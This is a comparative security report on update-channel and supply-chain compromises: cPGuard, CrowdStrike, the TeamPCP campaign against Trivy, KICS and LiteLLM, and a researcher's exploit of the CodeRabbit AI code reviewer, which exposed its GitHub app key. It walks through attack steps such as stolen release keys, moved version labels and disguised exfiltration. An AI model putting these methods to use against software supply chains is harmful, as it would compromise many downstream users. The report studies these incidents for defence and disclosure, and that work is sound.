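cPGuard runs on Linux servers that host websites. It scans for malware and automatically cleans infected website files, so it already has permission to change its customers' code. Its maker, OPSSHIELD, published two notices about the attack. Duggan (2026), in *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers*, gives the timeline from the second.

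| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 November, 15:38 | The attacker starts probing OPSSHIELD's billing portal |
| 16:34 | The attacker registers as a customer under a false identity and orders a free trial |
| 21:17 | The attacker installs the trial to study how it communicates with the licensing system |
| 21:40 and 21:51 | cPGuard flags and bans the attacker |
| 22:58 | The attacker can run commands on the billing and licensing server |
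| 2 November, 02:04 to 02:09 | The attacker uploads the fake update |
| 02:08 | Customers' servers begin installing it |
| 02:13 | The attacker copies three of OPSSHIELD's cloud servers |
| 03:20 | The period of installation ends |

The attacker went from the first probe to the fake update in about ten hours. Customers' servers began installing the update four minutes after the upload started, before it had finished. In a little over 70 minutes, about 2,950 servers ran it as root, the Linux account with full control of a machine.

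OPSSHIELD had some warning, since its own product banned the attacker twice. But the bans didn't protect the billing portal, and the attacker was running commands on the server behind it about an hour after the second ban.

*Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company thinks the attack was fast because the attackers used AI tools. The company infers this from the ten-hour figure, but a skilled person might have worked as quickly without AI.

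### What the fake update took

The update was a short script that collected scrambled passwords, the database password, the root account's keys for logging in to other machines, and its command history, which can contain more passwords. On some servers it also took keys to cloud storage. It left a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to regain full control. Separately, the attacker copied the names, contact details and scrambled passwords of about 7,900 customers from the billing server.

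The script sent the data it collected to OPSSHIELD's licensing server, where the attacker could retrieve it. Alum (2026) points out in *cPGuard Update Hijack* that a firewall set to trust the vendor's servers would not have flagged this traffic. The attacker therefore used customers' trust in OPSSHIELD both to deliver the script and to get the data out.

Late on 2 November, OPSSHIELD estimated that the attacker had retrieved 32 files, each from a different customer's server (The Hacker News, *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes*, 2026). Those servers are about 1% of the ones that ran the script. The estimate covers only the files known to have been taken by then, so the true number could be much higher.

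OPSSHIELD released a clean update that removes the backdoor, but customers still have to replace each stolen password or key on every machine that accepts it. Otherwise, the attacker could use a stolen login key to get into servers that never ran cPGuard.

### What OPSSHIELD had not established

Zorz reports that in early November OPSSHIELD still didn't know how the attacker got the key for uploading updates. Antipov (2026) writes in *Обновление cPGuard за 72 минуты поставило бэкдор почти на 3000 Linux-серверов*, a Russian news report, that the attacker stole it after breaking into the billing server, which is plausible. If the key was on that server, OPSSHIELD had used a payment system to store a secret that gave power over every customer's machine. If it wasn't, the attacker had some other way to reach it.

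The company also couldn't tell how the attacker was able to run commands on the billing server, because its logs didn't record the exact request. It found and patched two possible entry points.

Even the 70-minute figure is somewhat uncertain. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), the first of the two notices, includes sample log entries in which a server installs five fake versions between 02:46 and 12:46. The company warns that customers' timestamps may differ, and the entries may be only illustrative. If they came from a real server with its clock set to UTC, the fake updates kept arriving for at least ten hours. OPSSHIELD also says in the notice that it detected the attack within 12 hours, which would fit either duration. Antipov describes 70 minutes as the company's revised figure, so it is probably the better one.

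OPSSHIELD cut off the attacker's known access, revoked the stolen key, replaced the keys and passwords on its own servers, and began reissuing every customer's licence keys. As a precaution, it also decided to remove its support-access keys from customers' servers. These keys had let its support staff log in as root on servers where support access was turned on, which gave the company another route into its customers' machines besides the update channel.

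Attackers have hijacked other trusted updates, including those of the antivirus product eScan in January 2026 and the PC-cleaning tool CCleaner in 2017. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a group that compromised the security scanners KICS and Trivy in February and March 2026.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where it can see and block what other programs do. A serious error there normally crashes the whole machine.

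Attackers' methods change faster than CrowdStrike releases new versions of Falcon, so the company also sends out small files that describe new suspicious behaviour. The installed software reads these files without any change to its own code, and one of them caused the outage.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a feature added in February 2024 to detect misuse of the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. For each event, the feature compares a list of values with the patterns in the latest file. CrowdStrike's definition of the feature listed 21 values, but the code that collected them supplied only 20.

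The mismatch was harmless for five months because every file had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with a specific pattern in that position. The software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list into unrelated memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reverses the numbers, with software that expected 20 values and an update that provided 21. Both documents describe the same fault, in which the file followed the 21-value definition but the running code had 20 values.

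### Why testing missed the fault

CrowdStrike had run automated tests of the feature on every supported version of Windows and a stress test on a range of systems, and the first few files sent to customers worked normally. But all 12 automated test cases and the early files had a wildcard in the 21st position, so each success made the feature look more reliable without testing the broken part.

A separate program, the validator, checked every new file before release. It compared the 19 July file with the definition, found 21 values in both, and passed it. The validator did not run the file in the software customers used. Loading the file on a single test machine would very probably have soon caused a crash.

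Outside certification didn't help either. CrowdStrike submits each new version of Falcon for Microsoft's hardware and driver tests with the pattern files current at the time, but files written later don't go through those tests. CrowdStrike accurately describes these files as configuration data, not code, but one still crashed machines. Organisations that let an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes face a similar problem if they judge risk by file type. A change to a settings file may look safer than a change to code, but it can trigger a fault already in the code.

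Security against attackers would not have stopped the file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) addresses how the company protects its pattern files from tampering. Such protection can confirm that a file comes from CrowdStrike and is unaltered, but this file was genuine and would have passed. The company also concluded, with outside review, that an attacker could not have used the flaw to take over a machine.

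### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million Windows machines, and the news site Candid.Technology puts the number at more than 8 million.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but many that had could no longer download a correction. Falcon's driver loads early when Windows starts, to catch malware that also starts early. A machine with the faulty file could therefore crash, restart, load the file again and crash before it could download the corrected one. Someone often had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

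Repairing machines by hand took much longer than sending out the update. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), some were back within hours, but the company did not report roughly 99% of its Windows installations online again until 29 July, ten days after the update. That figure does not measure what the machines' owners lost during the outage.

cPGuard's customers had the opposite problem. Their servers kept running, so OPSSHIELD could send the clean version through the same channel that the attacker had used. But a server that seemed to work normally gave its owner little reason to suspect anything, and the stolen passwords remained useful after the repair.

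| | cPGuard, 2026 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An attacker with a stolen key | A fault that CrowdStrike's tests missed |
| Privileges | Root | Windows kernel |
| Time available to install | About 72 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Machines affected | About 2,950 | About 8.5 million |
| Visible effect | Little or none | Immediate crash |
| Could an automatic update repair it? | It removed the backdoor but could not recover stolen secrets | Often not, because the machine could not stay running |

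### How installation speed affects the damage

The two updates were available for almost the same length of time, but CrowdStrike's affected nearly 2,900 times as many machines. A rough estimate of an update's spread is the average number of machines that install it each minute multiplied by the number of minutes before someone stops it. That average was about 41 machines a minute for cPGuard and about 109,000 for CrowdStrike.

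Withdrawing CrowdStrike's file sooner would have helped, but releasing it more slowly at first would have helped more. If the company had withdrawn the file after ten minutes instead of 78, about a million machines would still have been affected, assuming they installed it at a steady pace. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines it eventually affected and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed, giving the company a clear reason to stop.

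Speed is a poor measure of harm when an attacker wants only a few victims. A threat bulletin from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, describes how attackers used the update service of the text editor Notepad++ to send a backdoor to selected users. Such an attacker may prefer few installations because a small attack is harder to notice. Counting machines also leaves out what each one was doing, and one stolen key to a company's main database may do more harm than a thousand crashed office computers.

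A faulty update, though, affects whoever receives it, and some attackers want to compromise as many machines as possible. In both cases, installation speed is a good guide to the likely damage, because the harm depends mostly on how many machines install the update before someone notices a problem and can stop it.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike fixed the specific fault quickly. By 27 July, its build tools rejected any feature whose definition and code did not match in the number of values, and the software that reads the files had a check to stop it reading past the end of the list. The company also began testing every field with a non-wildcard value, and it hired two outside firms to review the code and the release process.

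CrowdStrike's more general change was staged release. New pattern files now go to a small group of machines first, then to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike waits at each step to look for crashes and false alarms, and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Customers can also choose when and where their machines receive these files.

Staged release would probably have prevented most of the CrowdStrike outage, but it would have done less against the cPGuard attack. Crashes are easy to notice, whereas the cPGuard script copied files quietly, and OPSSHIELD could say only that it noticed within 12 hours. If each stage had lasted an hour, the script might have passed through several before anyone knew. The attacker also used a stolen key to upload the update directly to storage. Staging limits such an attacker only if the stolen key can't override it, for example because a separate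 system decides which machines may install a new version.

Microsoft has been working to let security products do more outside the kernel, where a fault would usually stop the product without crashing Windows. In August 2024, CrowdStrike wrote that a strong security product would still need a kernel driver for at least some functions until significant further work was done. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would give security companies a private preview of tools for building products that run outside the kernel. Running outside the kernel could make errors like CrowdStrike's less destructive. It would not have helped much against a script like cPGuard's, which needed permission to read secrets but didn't need to run in the kernel.

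### The cost of slower updates

Security vendors have good reason to send updates quickly. ISS customers, for instance, had only a day to update before the Witty worm struck. CrowdStrike sends pattern files separately from its software to get them out faster, and a customer who delays them gives up some protection against new attacks.

However, waiting an hour to watch the first few thousand machines does much less harm than waiting a week. CrowdStrike's changes suggest the company considered some delay acceptable. The right delay probably depends on the update. A fix for a flaw that criminals are already using justifies more risk than a new pattern for a technique that nobody has seen in an attack.

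A bad patch from most patching agents would spread more slowly, because maintainers still have to merge and release it. An agent that works on a hundred projects would usually reach users through a hundred different release schedules, so someone might notice a repeated mistake in one project before the others release it. A project that automatically merges an agent's patches and publishes the merged code removes most of this delay. If its users' machines also update automatically, the agent in effect has an update channel like cPGuard's or CrowdStrike's, even if nobody explicitly gave it permission to publish.

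## The Trivy scanner compromise of March 2026

In March 2026, attackers took over Trivy, Aqua Security's free vulnerability scanner, and used it to steal passwords and keys from organisations that ran it. Trivy looks for flaws but doesn't repair them, so it needs no permission to change the code it checks. The attackers could still publish malicious versions of other projects' software, because Trivy often ran on machines that held those projects' release credentials.

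### Why a scanner sits beside secrets

Trivy checks files, infrastructure settings and container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) for security flaws. Many projects run it in the build pipeline to scan each new version before release. According to *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), more than 10,000 automated workflows on GitHub refer to trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy there.

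Trend Micro (2026) points out that a scanner needs broad read access, including to the settings where pipelines commonly keep their publishing credentials. An attacker who controls the scanner can therefore collect secrets without exceeding the scanner's permissions. A project can run the scan in a separate environment without release credentials, but this takes extra work, and at least one victim, the AI software project LiteLLM, had not done it.

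### The February theft and the incomplete repair

Aqua used an automated account called aqua-bot for routine work on its open-source repositories. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured automation in Trivy's pipeline and stole a privileged token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Trend Micro says the token was aqua-bot's and the automation ran in response to pull requests, which outsiders can open. At least 33 workflows across Aqua's repositories used the token, so it was far more powerful than any one of them required. Proulx's company, Boost Security, had detected a weakness in Trivy's workflows in November 2025.

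Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but later found that some of the old ones still worked. According to the Trivy maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the maintainers did not cancel every credential at once, and the replacement took a few days. The advisory raises the possibility that an attacker with one working credential used it during that time to steal the new ones. Aqua has not publicly identified the credential that let the attackers back in.

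The token that Aqua failed to replace was probably not aqua-bot's, though that was the obvious candidate. Proulx first reported that Aqua had never replaced aqua-bot's token, but withdrew the claim after another researcher noticed that a scheduled job using it had failed six times in a row from 28 February before working again on 1 March. The job would fail this way if someone had cancelled the old token before supplying a new one.

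Cancelling all the old credentials before issuing new ones would have closed this gap, but every automated job that relied on the old ones would have stopped in the meantime. Avoiding that interruption is a good reason to replace credentials gradually in ordinary maintenance, but not after a theft, when the thief may be able to read each replacement as it arrives.

### The attack on 19 March

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of trivy-action's 77 version labels to altered code. (Proulx counted 75 of 76, but everyone agrees that one label was left unchanged.) They did the same to all seven labels of setup-trivy, a component that installs the scanner. They also used aqua-bot to start Trivy's automatic release process, which built and distributed a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4, through the usual channels.

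Aqua says its team discovered and contained the attack at about 20:38, roughly three hours after it began. However, the maintainers' own record of when each malicious item was available shows that the attack was far from fully contained by then.

| Altered item | Available from (UTC) | Until | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, 21:42 | 3 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, 17:43 | 19 March, 21:44 | 4 hours |
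| trivy-action | 19 March, 17:43 | 20 March, 05:40 | 12 hours |
| Two more Trivy versions on Docker Hub | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, 01:40 | 10 hours |

Aqua had found the attack by 20:38 but had not yet shut the attackers out. ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), an independent timeline, lists three more Aqua repositories where the attackers used aqua-bot to add secret-stealing pipeline files between 21:31 and 21:37.

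The attackers also tried to slow the response. They deleted the online discussion of the February theft, where users might have recognised that the same people were back. When a new discussion opened, dozens of accounts filled it with generic praise within seconds, which buried the technical messages.

On 22 March, the attackers uploaded two more malicious versions of Trivy to Docker Hub, a public store of container images. Later that day, some of Aqua's internal repositories appeared in public on GitHub. Aqua concluded that the attackers had regained access after it first tried to contain the breach. According to the advisory on GitHub, they used separately stolen Docker Hub credentials. Proulx had already listed Docker Hub credentials among the secrets exposed to the malicious release process on 19 March, so the attackers may have taken them then. This was the second time in a month that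 the attackers still had a working credential after Aqua had removed the visible damage.

### Why users noticed nothing

Pipelines usually identify outside components by version label, such as "0.34.2". On GitHub, a repository's owner can normally move a label to different code, though people tend to treat it as a permanent name for one piece of code. When the attackers moved trivy-action's labels, thousands of pipelines were already set up to fetch them. Each pipeline fetched the altered code the next time it ran, under the same version number. No one had to accept an update, and nothing in the user's own repository changed. Users who had set their pipelines to fetch one exact copy of the code were mostly unaffected.

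The real scan still ran, so checking that it had succeeded would not have revealed the theft. The altered script in trivy-action had 204 lines. According to Aqua's analysis, which draws on work by the security company Socket, about half of them stole secrets and the rest were the genuine scanning code. The script stole the secrets first, then ran the scan and gave the user the expected results. The malicious scanner program, version 0.69.4, ran the theft and the real scan at the same time.

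The script collected cloud keys, login keys, database passwords, publishing tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that differed from Aqua's by two swapped letters. If that failed, it could use a suitable token to post the encrypted data in a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account.

The attackers copied author names, dates and descriptions from the original changes, so the altered code's history looked plausible. The forgery was detectable because the copies lacked the originals' GitHub digital signature and because code supposedly written in 2021 was built on code from March 2026. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered releases. The badge meant that a release could no longer change, but it didn't show whether someone had changed its code before it was locked.

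Reviewing Trivy's source code would not have revealed the malicious scanner either, because the attackers left the main version of the code alone and added their own files during the release process. The package manager Homebrew accidentally tested this when its automation accepted version 0.69.4 within two hours. Homebrew builds programs from source, so its users got a clean copy with the malicious version's number.

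### The label that survived

Aqua Security gives two explanations for why the attackers left one trivy-action label, 0.35.0, unchanged. The first is that the label already pointed to the latest code, which the attackers were using as the base for their forgeries, so moving it would have been awkward and might have drawn attention. The second is that GitHub's immutable-releases feature protected it. But Aqua also warns on the same page that an "Immutable" badge does not stop someone from moving a label, which seems to contradict the second explanation.

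Protection is the better-supported explanation for why the 0.35.0 label wasn't moved. The maintainers' advisory says they turned the feature on for trivy-action on 4 March and published 0.35.0 after that. It also says they couldn't reuse the old label names when they cleaned up, because GitHub had come to treat the altered releases as immutable. The feature therefore does lock labels, including malicious ones. The two explanations could both be true, since the attackers may have had little reason to move a label that they also couldn't move. Neither Aqua nor the advisory reports a failed attempt to change it.

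If the protection worked, a setting the maintainers turned on after the February theft saved the newest version. It did not protect the older versions, which they had published before turning it on.

### Why Aqua's commercial product escaped

Aqua also sells a security product that contains its own copy of Trivy. The company found no indication that the attack affected this product. It explains that it builds and runs the product on systems separate from GitHub, which share no repositories, pipelines, secrets or signing systems with the open-source project, and that it adds new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review.

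Separate secrets made the stolen aqua-bot token useless against the commercial product's release process, while the delay kept out the malicious code. Trivy 0.69.4 was available for only about three hours, so even a one-day delay would have been enough, whether or not the reviewers could have spotted the theft code. The attack therefore provides little evidence about how good Aqua's review is.

This is Aqua's own account, and the company has an interest in reassuring paying customers. But it hired an outside investigation firm, Sygnia, and by 1 April Aqua had nearly finished the investigation without changing its conclusion. The isolation did not cover everything private at Aqua, since the attackers published some of its internal repositories. Slower intake also makes paying customers wait longer for scanner improvements, although a few days would matter little for most improvements.

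### Checkmarx and its KICS scanner

The attackers next used stolen credentials against another security company, Checkmarx, which makes KICS, a free scanner for infrastructure settings. On 23 March, they redirected 35 version labels of the component that runs KICS on GitHub to altered code, according to Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*. The altered code was available for almost four hours, until shortly after a user reported it.

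Aqua's page wrongly describes KICS as Aqua's own scanner, in a passage that refers readers to Wiz's research. Wiz names Checkmarx as the maker, and Checkmarx has published its own account of the attack. The error makes the KICS attack look like part of the breach at Aqua, when the attackers had reached a second company.

Checkmarx (2026) at first called Trivy the "likely vector". By June, with help from the investigation firm Mandiant, it stated that the attackers had got into its GitHub repositories on 19 March because of the Trivy attack. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reported that besides damaging KICS, the attackers had altered all 91 version labels of a second Checkmarx component, where earlier reports had mentioned only one.

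Like Aqua, Checkmarx had trouble with old credentials. It began replacing them in March, but on 22 April the attackers used some that remained in a cache to publish another set of malicious tools, including a KICS container image that was available for 28 minutes. On 9 May, seven weeks after the original theft, someone published a malicious version of a Checkmarx plugin for the build system Jenkins. The company thinks this too relied on access gained in March.

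### LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's leaders explain how they think the attack reached LiteLLM. The project's pipeline ran Trivy without specifying a fixed version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. A compromised copy of Trivy could therefore read the credentials during a scan, and the attackers could use them to publish a package under LiteLLM's name without changing the project's source code.

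This explanation fits the dates and the known behaviour of the malicious scanner, but LiteLLM was more cautious about it than Checkmarx was about its own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the team believed the attack was linked to Trivy, and Mandiant was still working to confirm the source in late March. Estimates of the harm are also uncertain. The headline of eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* states the exposure as fact, but the article says the attack may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations and that researchers' figures vary considerably.

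KICS and LiteLLM fit a pattern that the journalist Andy Greenberg described in Wired. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes his description at length. The group hides malware in a tool that programmers use, steals credentials from people who make other programming tools, and then puts malware in those tools too. Each round can give the attackers more victims than the last, even if each malicious version is available for less than an hour.

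### The European Commission and other victims

The best-documented victim outside the software industry is the European Commission. On 19 March, the attackers used the compromised scanner to steal a key to the cloud account behind the EU's public websites. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data may concern at least 29 other EU bodies. The Commission's security staff got their first alerts on 24 March, five days after the key was stolen and four days after Aqua removed the last of the original malicious code.

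CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy. It bases this on the matching date, the kind of credentials they sought and the Commission's use of a compromised version of the scanner. The last is the strongest evidence, since many attackers look for cloud keys.

Public evidence links attacks on some other projects to the same group but does not show that credentials stolen through Trivy made them possible. Microsoft (2026) places a malicious April version of the command-line tool for Bitwarden, a password manager, in the same campaign. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists the AI company Mercor as the campaign's first victim to publicly confirm a breach.

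| Victim | Evidence of a link to Trivy |
|---|---|
| Checkmarx and KICS | Checkmarx's investigation attributes the break-in to Trivy |
| European Commission | CERT-EU has high confidence; the Commission ran a compromised version |
| LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM believes Trivy was the source |
| Packages on npm, a public store of JavaScript code | Aqua, citing outside researchers, says attackers used publishing tokens stolen from pipelines |
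| Bitwarden's command-line tool | Microsoft places it in the same campaign |
| LiteLLM, October | None; the attacker entered through a different leaked key |

The group calls itself TeamPCP, and the malware contained that name. Aqua considered that someone else might have planted it, but thought the attribution plausible because the code resembled the group's earlier tools. In August, Australian police charged two men they allege were leading members. Police estimate that the campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). These figures cover all of the group's attacks, so they don't measure the harm done through Trivy alone.

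### LiteLLM's separate compromise in October

On 21 October 2026, an attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM. This attack was separate from the March compromise in that it used a means of access that did not exist in March. In late May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to a system the company used to run AI agents. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the team noticed quickly and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. The attacker used it on 10 October. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, so someone from TeamPCP could have been involved, but there is no evidence of it.

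LiteLLM (2026) also treats the two attacks as distinct, and explains why its improvements after March did not prevent the second. Those improvements included separate environments for scanning and publishing, and short-lived publishing credentials in place of permanent ones. They addressed the risk of a compromised scanner stealing a publishing credential. In October, the attacker instead took control of the release pipeline, which then built, signed and published the malicious version itself.

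The October attack is closer to the case of a patching agent than anything in March. The agent system held a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests. Read access can be enough for that, but this token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no further restrictions, so anyone who held it could change every repository in the organisation. The attacker used it to obtain two engineers' tokens, override the protection on the code and alter the release process.

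LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office, which should have stopped this release. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used two engineers' stolen tokens, one to start the release and the other to approve it.

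## The CodeRabbit flaw and its one key to many repositories

In January 2025, a security researcher obtained the private key for the GitHub app of CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer. The key gave access to the repositories of every customer who had installed the app, whereas the token in LiteLLM's agent system gave access to one organisation's repositories. CodeRabbit fixed the flaw within hours, and there is no public evidence that criminals ever used it. The incident is still the closest public case to an attacker taking over a widely installed patching agent.

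CodeRabbit reads each new pull request in a customer's repository and posts a review as a comment. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) gives a full account of a flaw in the tool. Amiet, who works for the security company Kudelski Security, published it in August 2025, seven months after reporting the flaw.

### How a code checker exposed the service's secrets

Besides its AI model, CodeRabbit ran dozens of conventional code-checking tools on customers' files. One of them, RuboCop, checks Ruby code and can load extensions, so a customer could make it run their own code.

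CodeRabbit had a sandbox for such tools but ran RuboCop outside it, on a production server where the tool could read the service's secrets. Amiet signed up for a free trial, as the cPGuard attacker later did with OPSSHIELD. He then submitted a pull request in his own private repository. The server ran his code, which sent him the secrets, including a database password, keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a GitLab token and the private key for CodeRabbit's GitHub app.

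The failure was outside the AI model, which reviewed the same pull request and flagged a critical security risk. But the warning was only a comment for the customer, who in this case was the attacker, and the server ran RuboCop anyway. A more capable model would not have helped unless CodeRabbit had also given it a way to stop the tool.

As in the antivirus engines, a program that read strangers' files had far more access than the reading required.

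### Why the private key mattered more than a token

A stolen token would have given access to one customer's account for a short time. An app gets its tokens by sending GitHub a short message signed with its private key, so anyone with a copy of CodeRabbit's key could get tokens from another computer. A thief needed only a customer's name to target them.

Amiet says a token lasts ten minutes, but it lasts an hour. He is probably referring to the signed message, which has a ten-minute limit in his demonstration program. The difference hardly matters to someone with the key, because GitHub says the key never expires.

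CodeRabbit's visible job was to write comments, but customers had also given it permission to write to code, issues and pull requests. The stolen key carried those permissions across many repositories. A thief could have copied private code or pushed changes to it. Branch protection rules would probably have blocked direct changes to a main branch, but Amiet points out that the thief could also have replaced the files in a project's published releases. Users would then have downloaded malware from the project's official page.

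CodeRabbit did not have permission to edit pipeline files, so a thief could not have directly rewritten the steps that handle a project's secrets. But Amiet warns that a thief who could push code might still have obtained those secrets if the pipeline had a weakness.

GitHub recommends keeping an app's private key in a vault that signs messages but never releases the key. An intruder on the server might still obtain signatures during the break-in, but could not steal the key. Wilcox (2026), whose employer runs many GitHub apps, writes that plenty of teams still load the key directly into the running service.

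### Whether the key opened a million repositories

The title of Amiet's account refers to write access to a million repositories. He took the number from CodeRabbit's website, which advertised "1 million repositories in review", and notes that it probably included repositories on GitLab and other platforms, which the GitHub key could not access. The GitLab token might have given access to some of those, but Amiet does not report trying it.

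Later retellings dropped this qualification. ReversingLabs, a software security company, wrote of "more than 1 million GitHub repositories".

GitHub itself showed over 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository. That was when Amiet wrote his account, so the figure may have been lower in January. A million repositories would average about 12 per installation, which is plausible because some customers are large organisations. The true number could be higher than the website's count, because the key would also open repositories that CodeRabbit could access but had never reviewed. A customer can grant it access to all of an organisation's repositories, including future ones.

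Amiet tested the key on only a couple of installations to avoid disrupting the service. He also listed the private repositories that CodeRabbit's own organisation had let the app access. His test is good evidence that the key worked, and GitHub's rules imply that it would have worked for the other installations. So "tens of thousands of accounts, and possibly a million repositories" is a fair description of what the key could access.

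Using all of that access at once would have been harder. Amiet estimated that going through the installations would take thousands of requests to GitHub and might exceed the app's quota. He thought a patient attacker would instead pick the most valuable of the several hundred thousand repositories and put malware into software that many other people use.

### The repair, and whether anyone else had the key

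Kudelski reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) gives the company's timetable:

| Time after the report | Action |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | Confirmed the flaw and turned RuboCop off |
| Within 3 hours | Replaced all the relevant keys and passwords |
| Within 12 hours | Moved RuboCop into the sandbox |

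CodeRabbit was right to close the known way in before replacing its credentials. Aqua Security replaced its credentials while an attacker may still have been able to read the new ones. CodeRabbit then checked its other services, found none running outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks that stop anyone from deploying a service outside it.

CodeRabbit claimed in the heading of its response that "No customer data was accessed". In the text, it made the weaker and more believable claim that an investigation had found no evidence of access to customer data or of malicious activity. Neither the company nor Amiet has said how long RuboCop had been running outside the sandbox, and anyone with a free trial could have found the same flaw during that time.

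An employee posting as curuinor on the discussion site Hacker News also wrote that no customer data was affected. Readers asked how CodeRabbit could know, and whether it had checked every use of the key with GitHub. A thief could have used the key from another computer without leaving any trace on CodeRabbit's servers. The employee did not answer, and the company did not specify in its response which records the investigators examined. Amiet's report describes the only known theft of the key, but the public evidence does not rule out an earlier one.

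Customers also heard about the flaw late. In April 2025, three months after the repair, CodeRabbit's chief executive co-wrote an article for Google Cloud about running untrusted code safely (Giannini and Gill's *50% faster merge and 50% fewer bugs*). Readers on Hacker News complained that it did not mention the January flaw. Keeping quiet protected customers only until the repair was finished, which took less than a day. Earlier notice would have let them check their repositories for unfamiliar changes.

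The employee added that CodeRabbit now keeps the app's private key in a vault. Other readers replied that this helps only if the service no longer gives the key to programs that touch customers' files. The company's newer design seems to address this problem. *LLMs Behind Bars*, a set of slides by CodeRabbit engineer Pai, describes keeping the program that directs the AI reviewer outside the sandbox and sending only individual commands into it. Pai advises designers to assume that secrets in a sandbox can always leak. Pai also says that CodeRabbit reaches more than two million repositories, twice the figure in Amiet's title.

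### Whether a reviewer needs write access

CodeRabbit once worked without write access to code. Its *FAQs*, an undated page from when the service used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, lists read access to code and write access only to pull requests, which is enough to post comments. Some other review tools still work this way. accessiBe's *What GitHub permissions does accessFlow Code Agent require?* describes one that checks pull requests for accessibility problems with read-only access to code.

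By August 2025, CodeRabbit was asking for write access to code as well. CodeRabbit's *Integrate with GitHub.com* gives the reason as "code review, issue management, and pull request generation features". Pull request generation is the most convincing of these. A person can propose a change from a separate copy of a project, but an app's permissions normally cover only the accounts that installed it, so the app has to create a branch in the customer's own repository. Sentry's *GitHub App Write Access FAQ* gives the same justification for this permission in a different product.

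GitHub's permissions are partly to blame. According to its *GitHub Permissions* document, the review tool Crocodile never changes code but needs write access to it just to mark a comment thread as resolved. One Hacker News reader suggested a separate permission for writing to the branches behind pull requests, which would let an app propose fixes without being able to change releases.

A tool that only reviews code can do most of its job with read access, while one that also writes repairs needs more. CodeRabbit put both functions in one app and made the larger set of permissions compulsory. When the networking project OVN-Kubernetes adopted it in June 2025, Seetharaman (2025), in *Turning on AI code review assistant's in OVN-Kubernetes project*, told the other participants that these permissions were "mandatory for it to be installed". Customers who wanted only comments therefore took on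 the risk of a repair tool. Two apps with separate keys would have avoided this, but customers who wanted both functions would have had to install both apps.

CodeRabbit has also promised on its authorisation page to write only when a user asks, "never on its own". That promise covers how the company's software behaves and would not have stopped someone who had stolen the key.

The permissions have grown again since the flaw:

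| Permission | Early service | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Write | Write | Write |
| Code | Read | Write | Write |
| Pipeline files | None | None | Write |

CodeRabbit says that its agents need the newest permission to repair failing pipelines or create new ones when a customer asks, and that code review alone never uses it. But the permission removes the main limit on what a thief could have done with the 2025 key. Existing customers are affected only if they accept the new permissions, because GitHub keeps an app on its old ones until then.

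### What CodeRabbit can now merge

CodeRabbit now patches code as well as reviewing it. Its security product scans a whole codebase and drafts fixes as pull requests. CodeRabbit says a person on the customer's team reviews and merges each fix, and that it "never merges one on its own".

On 28 September 2026, CodeRabbit (2026) announced optional rules that automatically merge pull requests meeting a customer's conditions for low risk. The required tests and reviews must pass first, and GitHub's branch protection still applies. The merge uses the CodeRabbit app's permissions, not an individual employee's. The announcement lists no exception for pull requests written by CodeRabbit's agent, so a customer with loose conditions and no required reviews might let CodeRabbit both write and merge a change.

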